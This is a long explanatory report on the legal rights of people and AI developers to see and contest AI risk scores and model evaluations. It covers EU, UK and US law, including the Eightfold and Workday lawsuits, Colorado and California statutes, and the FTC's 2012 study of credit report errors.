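# Rights to See and Contest AI Risk Scores and Model Evaluations

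## What would it mean to see and contest an AI safety assessment?

The term "AI safety assessment" covers two practices. An AI system may assess people, for example by estimating how likely a borrower is to default or by marking an account holder as a possible danger. People may also assess an AI system by testing what it can do and how safely it behaves. Either kind of assessment can be wrong, and either can lead to someone losing a job or stop a product launch. For these reasons, some propose that the assessed party, meaning the person or firm that the assessment is about, should have a right to see and contest it.

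Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that individuals should have a right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the fair procedure a government owes people before it takes something from them. Firms that build AI models are in a different position, because they often know more about their models than the evaluators do, whereas a person refused a loan usually knows far less than the company that scored her.

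### Who assesses whom

Assessments of people take the form of scores or flags. A risk score is a number or category that predicts a bad outcome, such as default or violence. Scoring extends well beyond lending. The Congressional Research Service's *Consumer and Credit Reporting, Scoring, and Related Policy Issues* (2024) lists scores that predict whether someone will file an insurance claim, overdraw a bank account, leave a utility bill unpaid or commit fraud. A safety flag marks a person or account as possibly dangerous and triggers a restriction or a report, for instance to the police. The developer is the firm that builds the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it to make decisions. The two are often separate companies, so a refused applicant may deal only with the deployer and never learn the developer's name.

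Eightfold AI sells employers hiring software that gives applicants a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. Two job seekers, Kistler and Bhaumik, are suing the company. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) describes how the tool works, largely from Eightfold's own publications. A language model compares the job description with the applicant's résumé, and the software then works out features such as the overlap in skills, the fit in seniority and the resemblance to people who already do the job well. It combines these into a prediction of success, using patterns from tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs. Although the score predicts success, a low one functions as a risk score. Recruiters get a ranked list and, the plaintiffs allege, typically read only the top of it. Kistler, who has about 19 years' experience in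 product and project management, applied in December 2025 for two senior product manager posts at PayPal, an Eightfold customer, and got no interview. She alleges that nobody gave her a copy of the assessment or a chance to correct it.

A model evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how safely it behaves. The developer, an outside body, or a government may run it. The developer's managers use the result to decide whether to release the model, customers use it to decide whether to buy, and officials may use it as grounds for restricting the model.

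Suppose a small company is about to sell a new language model, and an outside laboratory reports that the model gives competent help with breaking into computer networks and rates it dangerous. Two customers suspend their contracts. The company believes the laboratory tested an early version without the commercial product's filters. It can check much of this itself, since it has the model and the engineers. But it may not have the laboratory's test questions and marking scheme. The laboratory has a decent reason to keep those private, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass.

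### The steps of the right

"See and contest" is shorthand for six separate things, and an organisation can grant the early ones while withholding the later.

| Step | What the assessed party gets | Job applicant with a low score | Developer of a model rated dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Word that an assessment exists or that someone used it | A message that software ranked her | Word of the finding, ideally before publication |
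| Access | The assessment and the data behind it | Her score and the profile that the software built | The results, the version tested, the conditions of the test |
| Explanation | Why the assessment came out as it did | The features that pulled her score down | The reasoning from test results to "dangerous" |
| Dispute | A formal way to claim that the assessment or its data is wrong | A channel, a deadline and someone who must answer | A written objection, perhaps with the firm's own tests |
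| Human review | Reconsideration by a person who can change the result | A recruiter who reads the application afresh | A senior evaluator or an official |
| Remedy | A correction, and repair of what followed from the mistake | A new score while the job is still open | A corrected report that reaches readers of the old one |

Lyons and colleagues drew up a similar sequence in 2021, which *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises. Theirs adds a distinction between telling people about a decision and telling them that they may contest it. Kaminski and Urban distinguish contestation rules, where legislators fix the details in advance, down to deadlines and forms, from contestation standards, where legislators grant only a right to contest and leave the procedure to whoever applies it later.

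Governments have endorsed human review more readily than the other steps, at least on paper. *The right to human decision* (2026) lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those whose guidelines support review by a person with final authority. For firms, a right of reply is a weaker substitute for the whole sequence. It lets the assessed firm correct or answer the findings, but not block them.

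Public debate focuses mostly on explanation, but an explanation doesn't always give someone enough information to contest a decision. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives the example of a lender that rejects a loan application because the applicant has too little credit history and a high debt-to-income ratio, meaning that debt payments take up too much of her income. These reasons may accurately describe how the system reached its decision. But the applicant doesn't know what ratio the lender has on file, so she can't tell whether it includes a car loan she paid off last year. She doesn't know the cut-off either. Learning that her risk score was 0.73 wouldn't help, because she would have nothing to check it against and could only reply that she disagrees.

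If she can see the record and the car loan is there, she can support her complaint with a letter from the lender confirming that she repaid it. The later steps can still fail, and Stewart, whose paper also surveys 168 legal cases, sets out how. She may have nowhere to send the letter, the appeal desk may have no criteria for deciding who wins, or the desk may agree with her but leave the record unchanged. Access can also fail because the organisation kept no record. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out that nobody can contest a rule or an input that the decision maker never wrote down.

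The lender's reasons do serve as advice to pay down debts and apply again. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call this recourse, which helps a person get a better decision next time and assumes that the last one was right. They distinguish it from contestability, which gives her information she can use to demand that the lender revoke the last decision. They also separate both from justification, the question of whether anyone should use the model at all, which depends on its overall track record and is for experts to judge. Under their standard, an applicant contesting a decision needs only enough evidence to show a serious possibility of error, at which point a review should start.

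People who favour a right to contest usually expect it to reduce errors, since the assessed person knows things about herself that the scorer does not. Others defend it as a matter of respect. They think nobody should lose a job or a home without hearing the grounds and having a chance to answer them, even if the answer would not have changed the result. A third argument concerns power, since an organisation that has to show its evidence and answer objections has less room to be careless or act in bad faith. According to *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, most writers value contestability as a means to ends such as justice and autonomy, and only some treat it as valuable in itself.

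### Wrong facts and wrong predictions

How much these steps can achieve depends on the kind of mistake in the assessment. An input error is a false fact that goes into a score, while an inference error is a wrong prediction that the system draws from true facts.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, offer a notation that makes the difference exact. Applied to a loan, it runs as follows. Let y be the thing that the lender wants to know and cannot observe, with y = 1 if the applicant would default. Let x stand for the true facts about her and x̃ for the facts on file. Write p(x) for the real probability that someone with facts x defaults, and p̂ for the model's estimate of that probability. The lender chooses a cut-off τ and refuses the loan whenever

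p̂(x̃) > τ.

Three things can go wrong. First, the file can differ from the truth (x̃ ≠ x), which is an input error. Second, the model's estimate can differ from the risk that the true facts imply (p̂ ≠ p). Third, the estimate can be exactly right, but the applicant would have repaid anyway (p(x) > τ, but y = 0). The second and third are both inference errors, but better modelling could fix only the second. Fixing the third would require more information about the applicant.

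That last category can be large. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 20%, and 100 applicants each have a true risk of 25%. The lender refuses them all, though about 75 would have repaid. The file is accurate, the model estimated the risk correctly and the lender followed its own policy, yet the prediction was false for those 75 people. They can't prove it by pointing to a repaid loan, because nobody lent them the money.

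Huang and Grote give an example of each predicament. In one, Aisha applies for a mortgage, and the bank's automated system rejects her because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. The ratio is wrong, perhaps because of a clerical error or outdated data. She would notice the mistake immediately if the bank showed her the file. They conclude that checking the record with the person concerned is a much better way to catch such errors than any explanation of the model.

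Yaojun is harder to help. A hospital's model correctly identifies him as vegan and puts him at high risk of chronic fatigue because vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But he also has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron, so the usual link between diet and fatigue does not hold for him. If the model is right 95% of the time, Yaojun has to show that he is in the other 5%, which requires knowing something about anaemia as well as about himself.

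His case also shows that the boundary is not perfectly sharp, since the missing diagnosis could be seen as a kind of input error in an incomplete hospital file. But their tasks still differ in practice, because Aisha has to correct an existing entry, whereas Yaojun has to persuade someone that a fact the model doesn't take as an input should count.

Model evaluations can contain the same two kinds of error. If the laboratory in the earlier example tested an outdated version of the model, it made an input error, and checking the version number would reveal it. Overestimating what an amateur could do with the answers from the right version would be an inference error, and competent experts may never agree on whether the estimate was too high.

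### Why the evidence comes from credit reporting

A credit bureau is a company that compiles people's borrowing and repayment histories and sells them as credit reports. It gets most of its data from lenders, debt collectors and other firms, which are known as furnishers. The three largest American bureaus are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, and they hold information on more than 200 million consumers, according to Georgetown University's *Credit Reporting* (2025). Using figures from 2011, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, found that each of the three received monthly updates from about 10,000 furnishers on 1.3 billion accounts and other entries. Furnishing is voluntary, as the Congressional Research Service explains, and furnishers can choose what to report. Some report both timely and late payments, while others report only late ones. So two bureaus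 can hold different files on the same person even when no one has made a mistake.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gave Americans most of the steps in the table above. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must tell her so in an adverse action notice. She can see her report and dispute anything in it that is inaccurate or incomplete. The Senate committee behind the law reasoned that someone who does not know that a report led to his rejection has no chance to "tell his side of the story" (quoted in Kistler and Bhaumik). People have used these rights for more than half a century, leaving records that researchers can count. The regulator, the CFPB (2022), reported that complaints about inaccurate reports and the dispute process make up a significant share of everything consumers send it. Hiring scores and model evaluations have no comparable record of people using such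 rights.

The analogy is weak in one respect, because a credit report is mostly a list of checkable facts and an AI score is a prediction. The CFPB's page *What is a credit reporting company?* lists the usual contents of a report, such as the original amount of a loan, the limit on a card, late payments and bankruptcies. A bank statement or court record can settle a dispute about almost any of these, but no document can settle what someone would have done. Credit scores are predictions too, but the right to dispute covers the information in the report, so a borrower who accepts every entry and still thinks her score is wrong has nothing to dispute. Credit reporting therefore offers good evidence about input errors but little about inference errors.

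Hiring scores are largely predictions, and some of the inputs to Eightfold's scores are guesses too. According to Kistler and Bhaumik, one feature estimates how likely the candidate is to join a company like the one hiring, and Eightfold's privacy policy mentions inferences about attitudes and intelligence. It is hard to see what evidence an applicant could submit to refute an inferred attitude. Each score also applies to only one person and one job, so a successful challenge may not carry over to the next application.

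The gap was narrower in 1970 than it looks now. When Senator William Proxmire introduced the bill, he described a company with files on 45 million people that covered drinking, marital quarrels and adultery, much of it drawn from conversations with neighbours. Congress intended the law to cover opinions about people as well as debts, so it includes reports on "character" and "general reputation". Most of the evidence gathered since then concerns accounts and payments.

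If credit disputes go badly even when a bank statement can settle them, disputes over AI predictions would probably go badly too. Success in credit disputes would be weaker evidence that AI disputes would succeed. Failure in credit doesn't guarantee failure in AI, though, because credit has its own problems. A bureau handles data from thousands of furnishers and is paid mostly by the firms that use its reports. An employer with a single software supplier might correct a mistake faster.

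The comparison with credit reporting fails in a different way for model evaluations. A developer can check whether a model completed a task by running the test again, which often makes the result easier to verify than an entry in a credit file. But concluding from that result that the model is dangerous requires predicting what strangers will do with it. A developer with engineers and lawyers is also more like a company facing inspectors or rating agencies, some of which let the company comment on a draft, than a consumer trying to understand a form letter.

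## What rights does the law now give a person scored by AI?

A person scored by AI has the most extensive rights in the European Union, provided that no human took a real part in the decision. If a recruiter or loan officer did take part, the person scored may have a stronger claim to a new human review in Colorado once its new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Elsewhere in the United States, much depends on whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers AI scores. A federal judge heard argument on that question in August 2026 but apparently has not yet ruled.

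### Europe: decisions without a human

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, governs almost any use of personal data by companies and public bodies. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. Organisations may still automate such decisions if a contract makes it necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

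Articles 13 and 14 oblige the organisation to tell her that it makes such decisions, even if she doesn't ask. Under Article 15 she can demand a copy of her personal data, whether or not a decision was automated. For an Article 22 decision she can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 16 lets her have inaccurate data corrected. If the organisation refuses any of this, she can complain to a national data protection authority, which can order it to comply and fine it. She can also go to court and claim compensation.

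On paper, European law covers every step from notice to remedy. But the word "solely" causes difficulty, because scoring often involves two firms, and each can say that the other made the decision. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), a case before the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, a German lender had refused someone a loan after getting a score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers made the decisions. The lender could hardly explain a score it had not calculated. In December 2023 the Court closed this gap by holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

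Hiring software also involves two firms, a vendor that scores applicants and an employer that decides whom to interview. If an employer in the EU interviews only the candidates at the top of the vendor's ranking, a low-scoring applicant can plausibly argue that the vendor made an automated decision about her. But the Court did not say how strongly the employer must rely on the score, and Article 22 may not apply if a recruiter also reads the résumé. The applicant can't see how the recruiter used the score, yet she would need evidence of this to show that anyone owes her an explanation.

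### What counts as an explanation

The leading case on explanations is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. When she asked how the firm had reached that result, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score showing that her credit standing was very good.

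An Austrian court held in October 2019 that this was not a sufficient explanation. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the company had complied, although the company had told CK nothing more. She sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the company would have to hand over. The expert listed her data, the mathematical formula, the value the company gave her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the company had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

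The Court of Justice required less than this. CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, since she could not be expected to follow either. The company cannot argue that its model is too complicated to explain. She must be able to understand which of her data it used, and if the score it showed her differed from the one the operator acted on, the company must explain the difference.

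The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. A company could comply by telling her, for example, that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years. Huang and Grote would call this recourse. But the Court also said the explanation is mainly meant to let her contest the decision. The two statements are compatible only if she also learns what data the company has on file. If the file says she has lived at her address for one year, but she has lived there for five, she can then spot the input error.

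To check accuracy, she has to rely on her separate right to a copy of her data, which the Court said is the proper route. Even with that copy and the explanation, she can't tell whether the model estimated her risk correctly, because the evidence for that is in other people's records. The expert's list of scores would have helped a little by showing whether the company treated similar people alike.

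Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, and an Austrian statute generally denied access in such cases. The Court rejected any such blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. According to the regulation's preamble, the outcome "should not be a refusal to provide all information".

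This is a real gain for the assessed party, because the company no longer judges its own claim. However, the authority needs staff who can read a scoring formula, and the process is so slow that few people would see it through over a €10 phone contract, as in CK's case. CK won her first judgment in October 2019. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered the Vienna court's questions in February 2025, and the case then went back to Vienna.

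### Article 86 and two changes to European law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not based solely on automated processing. Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, which includes systems for hiring, credit scoring, life and health insurance, and public benefits. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she may obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

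The article does not cover systems that run critical infrastructure, allows exceptions under other EU or national law, and applies only where EU law does not already give the same right. It is wider than Article 22, because an applicant could use it even if the recruiter read both her score and her résumé. But it gives her no way to dispute the decision or get it reviewed, so it takes her only as far as the third of the six steps.

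It is not entirely clear whether Article 86 applies yet. Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, Regulation 2026/1744 came into force and postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards that companies need were late. A summary by the law firm Cooley does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions or among those that kept their dates.

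The layout of the Act suggests that the right in Article 86 has applied since August 2026, because that article is in Chapter IX, with the remedies, while the duties on high-risk systems are in Chapter III. But Article 6, the rule that makes a system "high-risk", is also in Chapter III, and the European Commission's original proposal would have postponed that part of the chapter too. A deployer could therefore argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so there is nothing yet to explain. The first reading seems somewhat stronger, because Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, but it might not succeed in court.

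Even on that reading, the right is hard to use for now. Article 26(11) will require deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system on them, but as part of Chapter III it does not apply until December 2027. Until then, an applicant may be entitled to ask for an explanation, but the AI Act does not require anyone to tell her that such a system was used.

Article 22 of the GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting it to list when organisations may make fully automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The three permitted situations would stay the same, but a company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision, which would make that exception much easier to use. People would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. This proposal is separate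 from Regulation 2026/1744, and the current Article 22 remains in force unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt the new one.

### The United Kingdom's reform

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but it has already loosened the limits on automated decisions further than the EU has. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations can automate significant decisions on almost any lawful ground. The old restriction now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

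In exchange, the organisation must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision. A recruiter who clicks through a ranked list without reading the applications would probably not count as meaningfully involved.

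A British applicant has thus lost most of her power to object to a decision merely because it is automated, but she can still challenge the decision itself. She also keeps the general rights to see and correct her data. British courts may consider *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* but are not bound by them, so it is less certain what a British lender has to explain.

### Is an AI hiring score a "consumer report"?

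The United States has no general data protection law like the GDPR. Federal law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whatever tool they used, but no federal statute clearly does the same for AI hiring scores. Kistler and Bhaumik, the two job seekers suing Eightfold, want a court to hold that the Fair Credit Reporting Act already covers these scores.

The Act applies only if two definitions are met, neither of which mentions technology. A "consumer report" is information from a consumer reporting agency about such things as a person's character, reputation or personal characteristics, which someone uses, or expects to use, to decide about credit, insurance or a job. A "consumer reporting agency" is, roughly, anyone who regularly assembles or evaluates information about consumers, for a fee, to supply such reports to others.

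The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold both assembles and evaluates: it gathers social media profiles, location data and records of internet and device activity, turns them into a score and sells the score to employers choosing whom to interview. On this theory, as the National Law Review points out, they need only show that Eightfold compiled consumer reports without following the procedures the Act requires. They don't have to prove that the software was biased or that their scores were wrong. Damages run from $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so the total could be large for a company whose database covers a billion profiles.

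Eightfold replies that it makes software that employers build into their own HR systems to analyse what candidates have given them, according to a summary of its motion to dismiss in MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). In a further brief in July, Eightfold denied compiling dossiers from outside sources or selling reports. It argued that the Act does not cover "every party or software that touches consumer information", according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). The company may also be able to use an exemption for information that comes only from a firm's own transactions or experiences with the consumer.

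Whether Eightfold should be treated as a credit bureau depends largely on where its data comes from. If Eightfold only arranges the résumé an applicant sent to PayPal, its software resembles an elaborate spreadsheet, and it would be odd to treat the company as a credit bureau. If Eightfold adds material from elsewhere, PayPal is buying information it did not have about the applicant, as employers have always done from background-check companies. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, which helps Kistler and Bhaumik at this stage.

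The law firm Fox Rothschild's commentary *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) argues that the case for treating a tool's output as a consumer report is stronger when the tool infers a person's qualities than when it only organises facts, such as job titles. Polenberg's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) objects that treating such output as a consumer report would stretch an old statute to cover tool builders, and that legislators should settle the matter. The objection has some force, since Congress did not have ranking software in mind in 1970. But Congress did write "evaluating" into the definition, and a court that reads the word narrowly would leave many applicants with no right to see or contest their scores until legislators act.

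In 2024 the CFPB, the federal regulator, issued guidance that the Act covers algorithmic employment scores, but it withdrew the guidance in 2025 under the Trump administration. *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), a survey by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, notes that the withdrawal left the statute unchanged. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal court for the Northern District of California heard argument on Eightfold's motion on 4 August 2026. She had not ruled by early September and seems not to have ruled since.

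If the plaintiffs eventually win, employers would need an applicant's written permission before getting her report. They would also have to give her a copy before rejecting her, and she could dispute what it contained. She might still not see the score, because the Act lets a reporting agency leave "credit scores or any other risk scores or predictors" out of the file it provides on request. The employer's copy would presumably include the score if the score is the report. Even then, Kistler could get a wrong job title corrected, but it is unclear what correcting a Match Score of 2.5 would involve.

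People can also sue for discrimination to obtain the evidence, though this is expensive. In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in February 2023, job applicants are suing the maker of another screening tool for bias by race, age and disability. The court has let them proceed on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent. In May 2026 a magistrate judge held that Workday may keep confidential the bias tests it ran at its lawyers' direction, but not facts about how its tools perform. The plaintiffs may therefore see data that an ordinary applicant never would, but only because they allege discrimination, and more than three years after they sued.

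### Colorado drops assessments and keeps individual rights

From 1 January 2027, an applicant in Colorado won't need to prove that an AI score is a consumer report. The state passed the first broad American AI law in 2024. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, run risk management programmes and assess each high-risk system every year. It would also have entitled a person who was refused to the principal reasons, a chance to correct her data and an appeal.

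None of this took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, arguing among other things that the law compelled speech, and the US Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side. The court suspended enforcement, and in May the governor signed a replacement. Legislators dropped the risk programmes and impact assessments, which would have applied whether or not anyone complained, but kept most of the rights that a person has to ask to use.

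Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies when an automated output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. It covers decisions on education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. Kistler's recruiter could read every résumé on the list and the law would still apply, as long as the ranking affected the outcome. This test is much broader than Article 22's.

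The deployer must give notice before it uses the system, though a prominent public posting is enough. If the decision goes against the person, the deployer has 30 days to describe in plain language what part the system played. An employer may well have filled the job by then. The deployer must also tell the person how to learn the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data involved. The person can then request their data, have factual errors corrected, and ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration".

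The right to correction covers only facts, and the statute does not require anyone to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". Aisha could make her bank fix the wrong debt-to-income ratio on her mortgage file, but someone in Yaojun's position could only ask for a human review. European law is less definite. Guidelines that EU regulators adopted in 2017 suggest that people may also challenge the category a company has put them in, at least where the company relied on wrong information.

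Colorado's statute requires the person reviewing a decision to have the authority to override it and training for the task. The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. But a company has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which the statute does not define. An employer with 5,000 applicants for one post will probably argue that it could not reconsider them all.

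Colorado also protects trade secrets more than Europe does. A company may withhold them as long as it tells the person that it is doing so, whereas under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* it must submit them to an authority or a court. Colorado's law does not cover content moderation, fraud prevention, cybersecurity or the detection of money laundering, so many safety flags fall outside it.

Some details depend on rules that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, must adopt by 1 January 2027. He published a first draft in August 2026. It would require deployers to give the principal reasons for an adverse outcome, and a vague reference to "internal policies" would not be enough, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. This would restore a requirement from the 2024 law that the new statute had dropped. The draft also strengthens the independence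 of the human reviewer, according to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026). Weiser's office planned a revised draft for September and a public hearing on 26 October.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. The Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), explains that until 2030 he must first give the company 60 days to fix a violation, if he thinks it can be fixed. The Act creates no new right to sue. An applicant whose employer ignores her request for review can therefore complain to his office, which may or may not act. The law may still change, because xAI's lawsuit is only on hold and the company can ask the court for an injunction once the final rules are out.

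### California and the other states

The California privacy agency's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. They cover decisions about jobs, lending, housing, education and health care, but only where the technology replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making. This makes them closer to Article 22 than to Colorado's law. Businesses must notify people before using such a system. If a person asks, the business must explain the system's logic and the outcome it produced for that person.

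She can also opt out of the automated decision, unless the business offers an appeal to a human who can overturn it. In hiring, a business can refuse both the opt-out and the appeal if its tool works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate. The privacy agency and the state's attorney general enforce the rules, and individuals cannot sue under them. *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026), a post on the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, reports that Colorado's law covers various sets of data that California's rules exempt. Those exemptions cover much of the data that banks and credit bureaus hold, so California's rules are less useful to a refused borrower than they first appear.

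California has gone further for people who already have a job. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a "No Robo Bosses" bill in October 2025, objecting that its restrictions and notice requirements were too broad. He signed a revised version, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to fire or discipline someone. Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), citing CNBC's coverage, reports that if employers rely primarily on such a system, a human reviewer must back up the decision with other evidence, such as personnel files or a manager's evaluation. The employee gets written notice afterwards and the name of a person who can explain the decision.

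Here the employer must carry out the review before it acts, so the employee does not have to discover the problem and ask for a review. The law does not help Kistler because it does not cover hiring.

The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that the bill narrowed as it moved through the legislature. Early drafts entitled workers to a copy of the last 12 months of data the system had used, and let them sue for damages. The final law entitles employees only to a description of the data. It leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. A warehouse worker told only that the system used "attendance records" couldn't tell whether it had counted her approved medical leave as absence.

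Other states' laws mostly require only notice. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants and staff when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and firing. Its human rights department proposed rules in May on what the notice must contain, then withdrew them less than three weeks later. From October 2027, Connecticut will require a more detailed notice that names the product and the categories of data it analyses. The law firm Epstein Becker Green expects these employment laws to survive even if Congress limits state regulation of AI, because the leading federal draft would only stop states from regulating how companies develop models.

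| Regime | Notice | Access | Explanation | Dispute | Human review | Remedy and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR, fully automated decisions (in force) | Yes | Copy of data, including the score | Procedure and principles applied | Yes | Yes, under contract or consent | Correction, compensation; regulator or own lawsuit |
| EU, AI Act Article 86 (probably since August 2026) | Separate duty from December 2027 | No | Role of the AI and main elements of the decision | No | No | Complaint to a regulator |
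| UK, 2025 Act, fully automated decisions (since February 2026) | Yes | Copy of data | Information about the decision | Yes | Yes | Correction, compensation; regulator or own lawsuit |
| US, Fair Credit Reporting Act (cover for AI hiring scores undecided) | Before the report and before rejection | Report, perhaps without the score | No reasons required in hiring | Facts in the file | No | Correction, damages; regulators or own lawsuit |
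| Colorado (from January 2027) | Before use and after an adverse outcome | Personal data on request | Role of the AI; draft rules add principal reasons | Facts, not scores | Where "commercially reasonable" | Correction; attorney general only |
| California privacy rules (from January 2027) | Before use | Personal data on request | Logic and outcome | Facts, under general privacy law | Appeal or opt-out, with exceptions for hiring | Correction; privacy agency or attorney general |
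| California SB 947, firing and discipline (from July 2027) | After the decision | Description of data | From a named contact | None in the digest | By the employer, before the decision | $500 penalty; Labor Commissioner or prosecutors |

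## How often are risk scores and the records behind them wrong?

According to a 2012 study, about one in five Americans had a credit report error that a bureau changed after a dispute, and about one in twenty had an error serious enough to raise the cost of a car loan. Nobody seems to have repeated the study since. Errors seem to be much more common in criminal background checks, though the evidence is weaker. Automated flags range from nearly always right to nearly always wrong, depending partly on how rare the thing they are meant to detect is.

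### The 2012 count

In 2003, Congress ordered a national study of credit report accuracy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, published the main results in its *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012). The FTC drew a random sample from the three big credit bureaus' files and invited about 28,500 people to take part. Just under 4% of those it reached took part. The study had usable data from 1,001 participants and covered 2,968 credit reports, since nearly everyone had one from each bureau.

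Each participant went through her reports by phone with a study associate, who could clear up some suspected errors, such as an unfamiliar company name. If she still thought an entry was wrong, the associate decided whether it was "potentially material", meaning the kind of information that goes into a credit score. A late payment, a debt in collection or somebody else's account qualified, but a misspelled name did not. The associate then wrote a dispute letter to each bureau concerned and sent it, already stamped, to the participant, who only had to sign it, add her identifying details and post it.

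The FTC also wanted to know how much each error mattered. Fair Isaac, which produces the widely used FICO score, kept a frozen copy of the original report. At least eight weeks after the letters went out, the associate pulled a new report to see what the bureau had changed. Fair Isaac applied only those changes to the frozen copy and recalculated the score, so that ordinary events since then, such as a new card balance, could not affect the comparison.

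| Stage | People (of 1,001) | Reports (of 2,968) |
|---|---|---|
| Participant identified a possibly material error | 263 (26.3%) | 572 (19.3%) |
| Bureau changed something after the dispute | 206 (20.6%) | 399 (13.4%) |
| Credit score changed | 129 (12.9%) | 211 (7.1%) |
| Score moved into a better risk tier | 52 (5.2%) | 65 (2.2%) |

The tiers in the last row are Fair Isaac's bands for car loans, with cut-offs at 590, 620, 660, 690 and 720. In May 2012, a borrower in the top band might pay as little as 3.7% interest on a five-year loan, while one with a score between 500 and 589 might pay about 17.3%. For more than half of the 129 people, the largest score change on any report was under 20 points, but 27 gained at least 50 points on one or more reports.

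### Why 5%, 20% and 26% all circulate

The three percentages measure different things. About 26% of participants found what they thought was an error that could affect a score. For about 20%, a bureau then changed something. About 5% had an error that probably affected the price of a loan. The Federal Trade Commission opened its press release with the 5% figure and put "one in five" in the next sentence. The Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA), which represents the bureaus, added the word "just" when it quoted the 5% figure.

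Counting reports instead of people lowers every figure, because someone with a mistake at one bureau usually has two other reports without it. The 5% becomes 2.2%, so a bureau could say that nearly 98% of credit reports contain no costly error. The per-person figure is more useful for deciding whether people should check their files, but it can exaggerate the harm when a lender looks at all three reports, since two good ones may offset the bad one. Turner, Varghese and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies*, point out that 4.1% of the FTC's participants had a score change of 30 points or more on at least one report, but only 1.6% had an average change that large across all three.

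The 5% also depends on how lenders divide scores into bands. With four broader bands that the CFPB had used, the FTC found that only 37 people, or 3.7%, moved up. The figure leaves out harm that doesn't come from a score. An employer who reads the report itself might be put off by a false debt that barely changes the person's Fair Isaac score.

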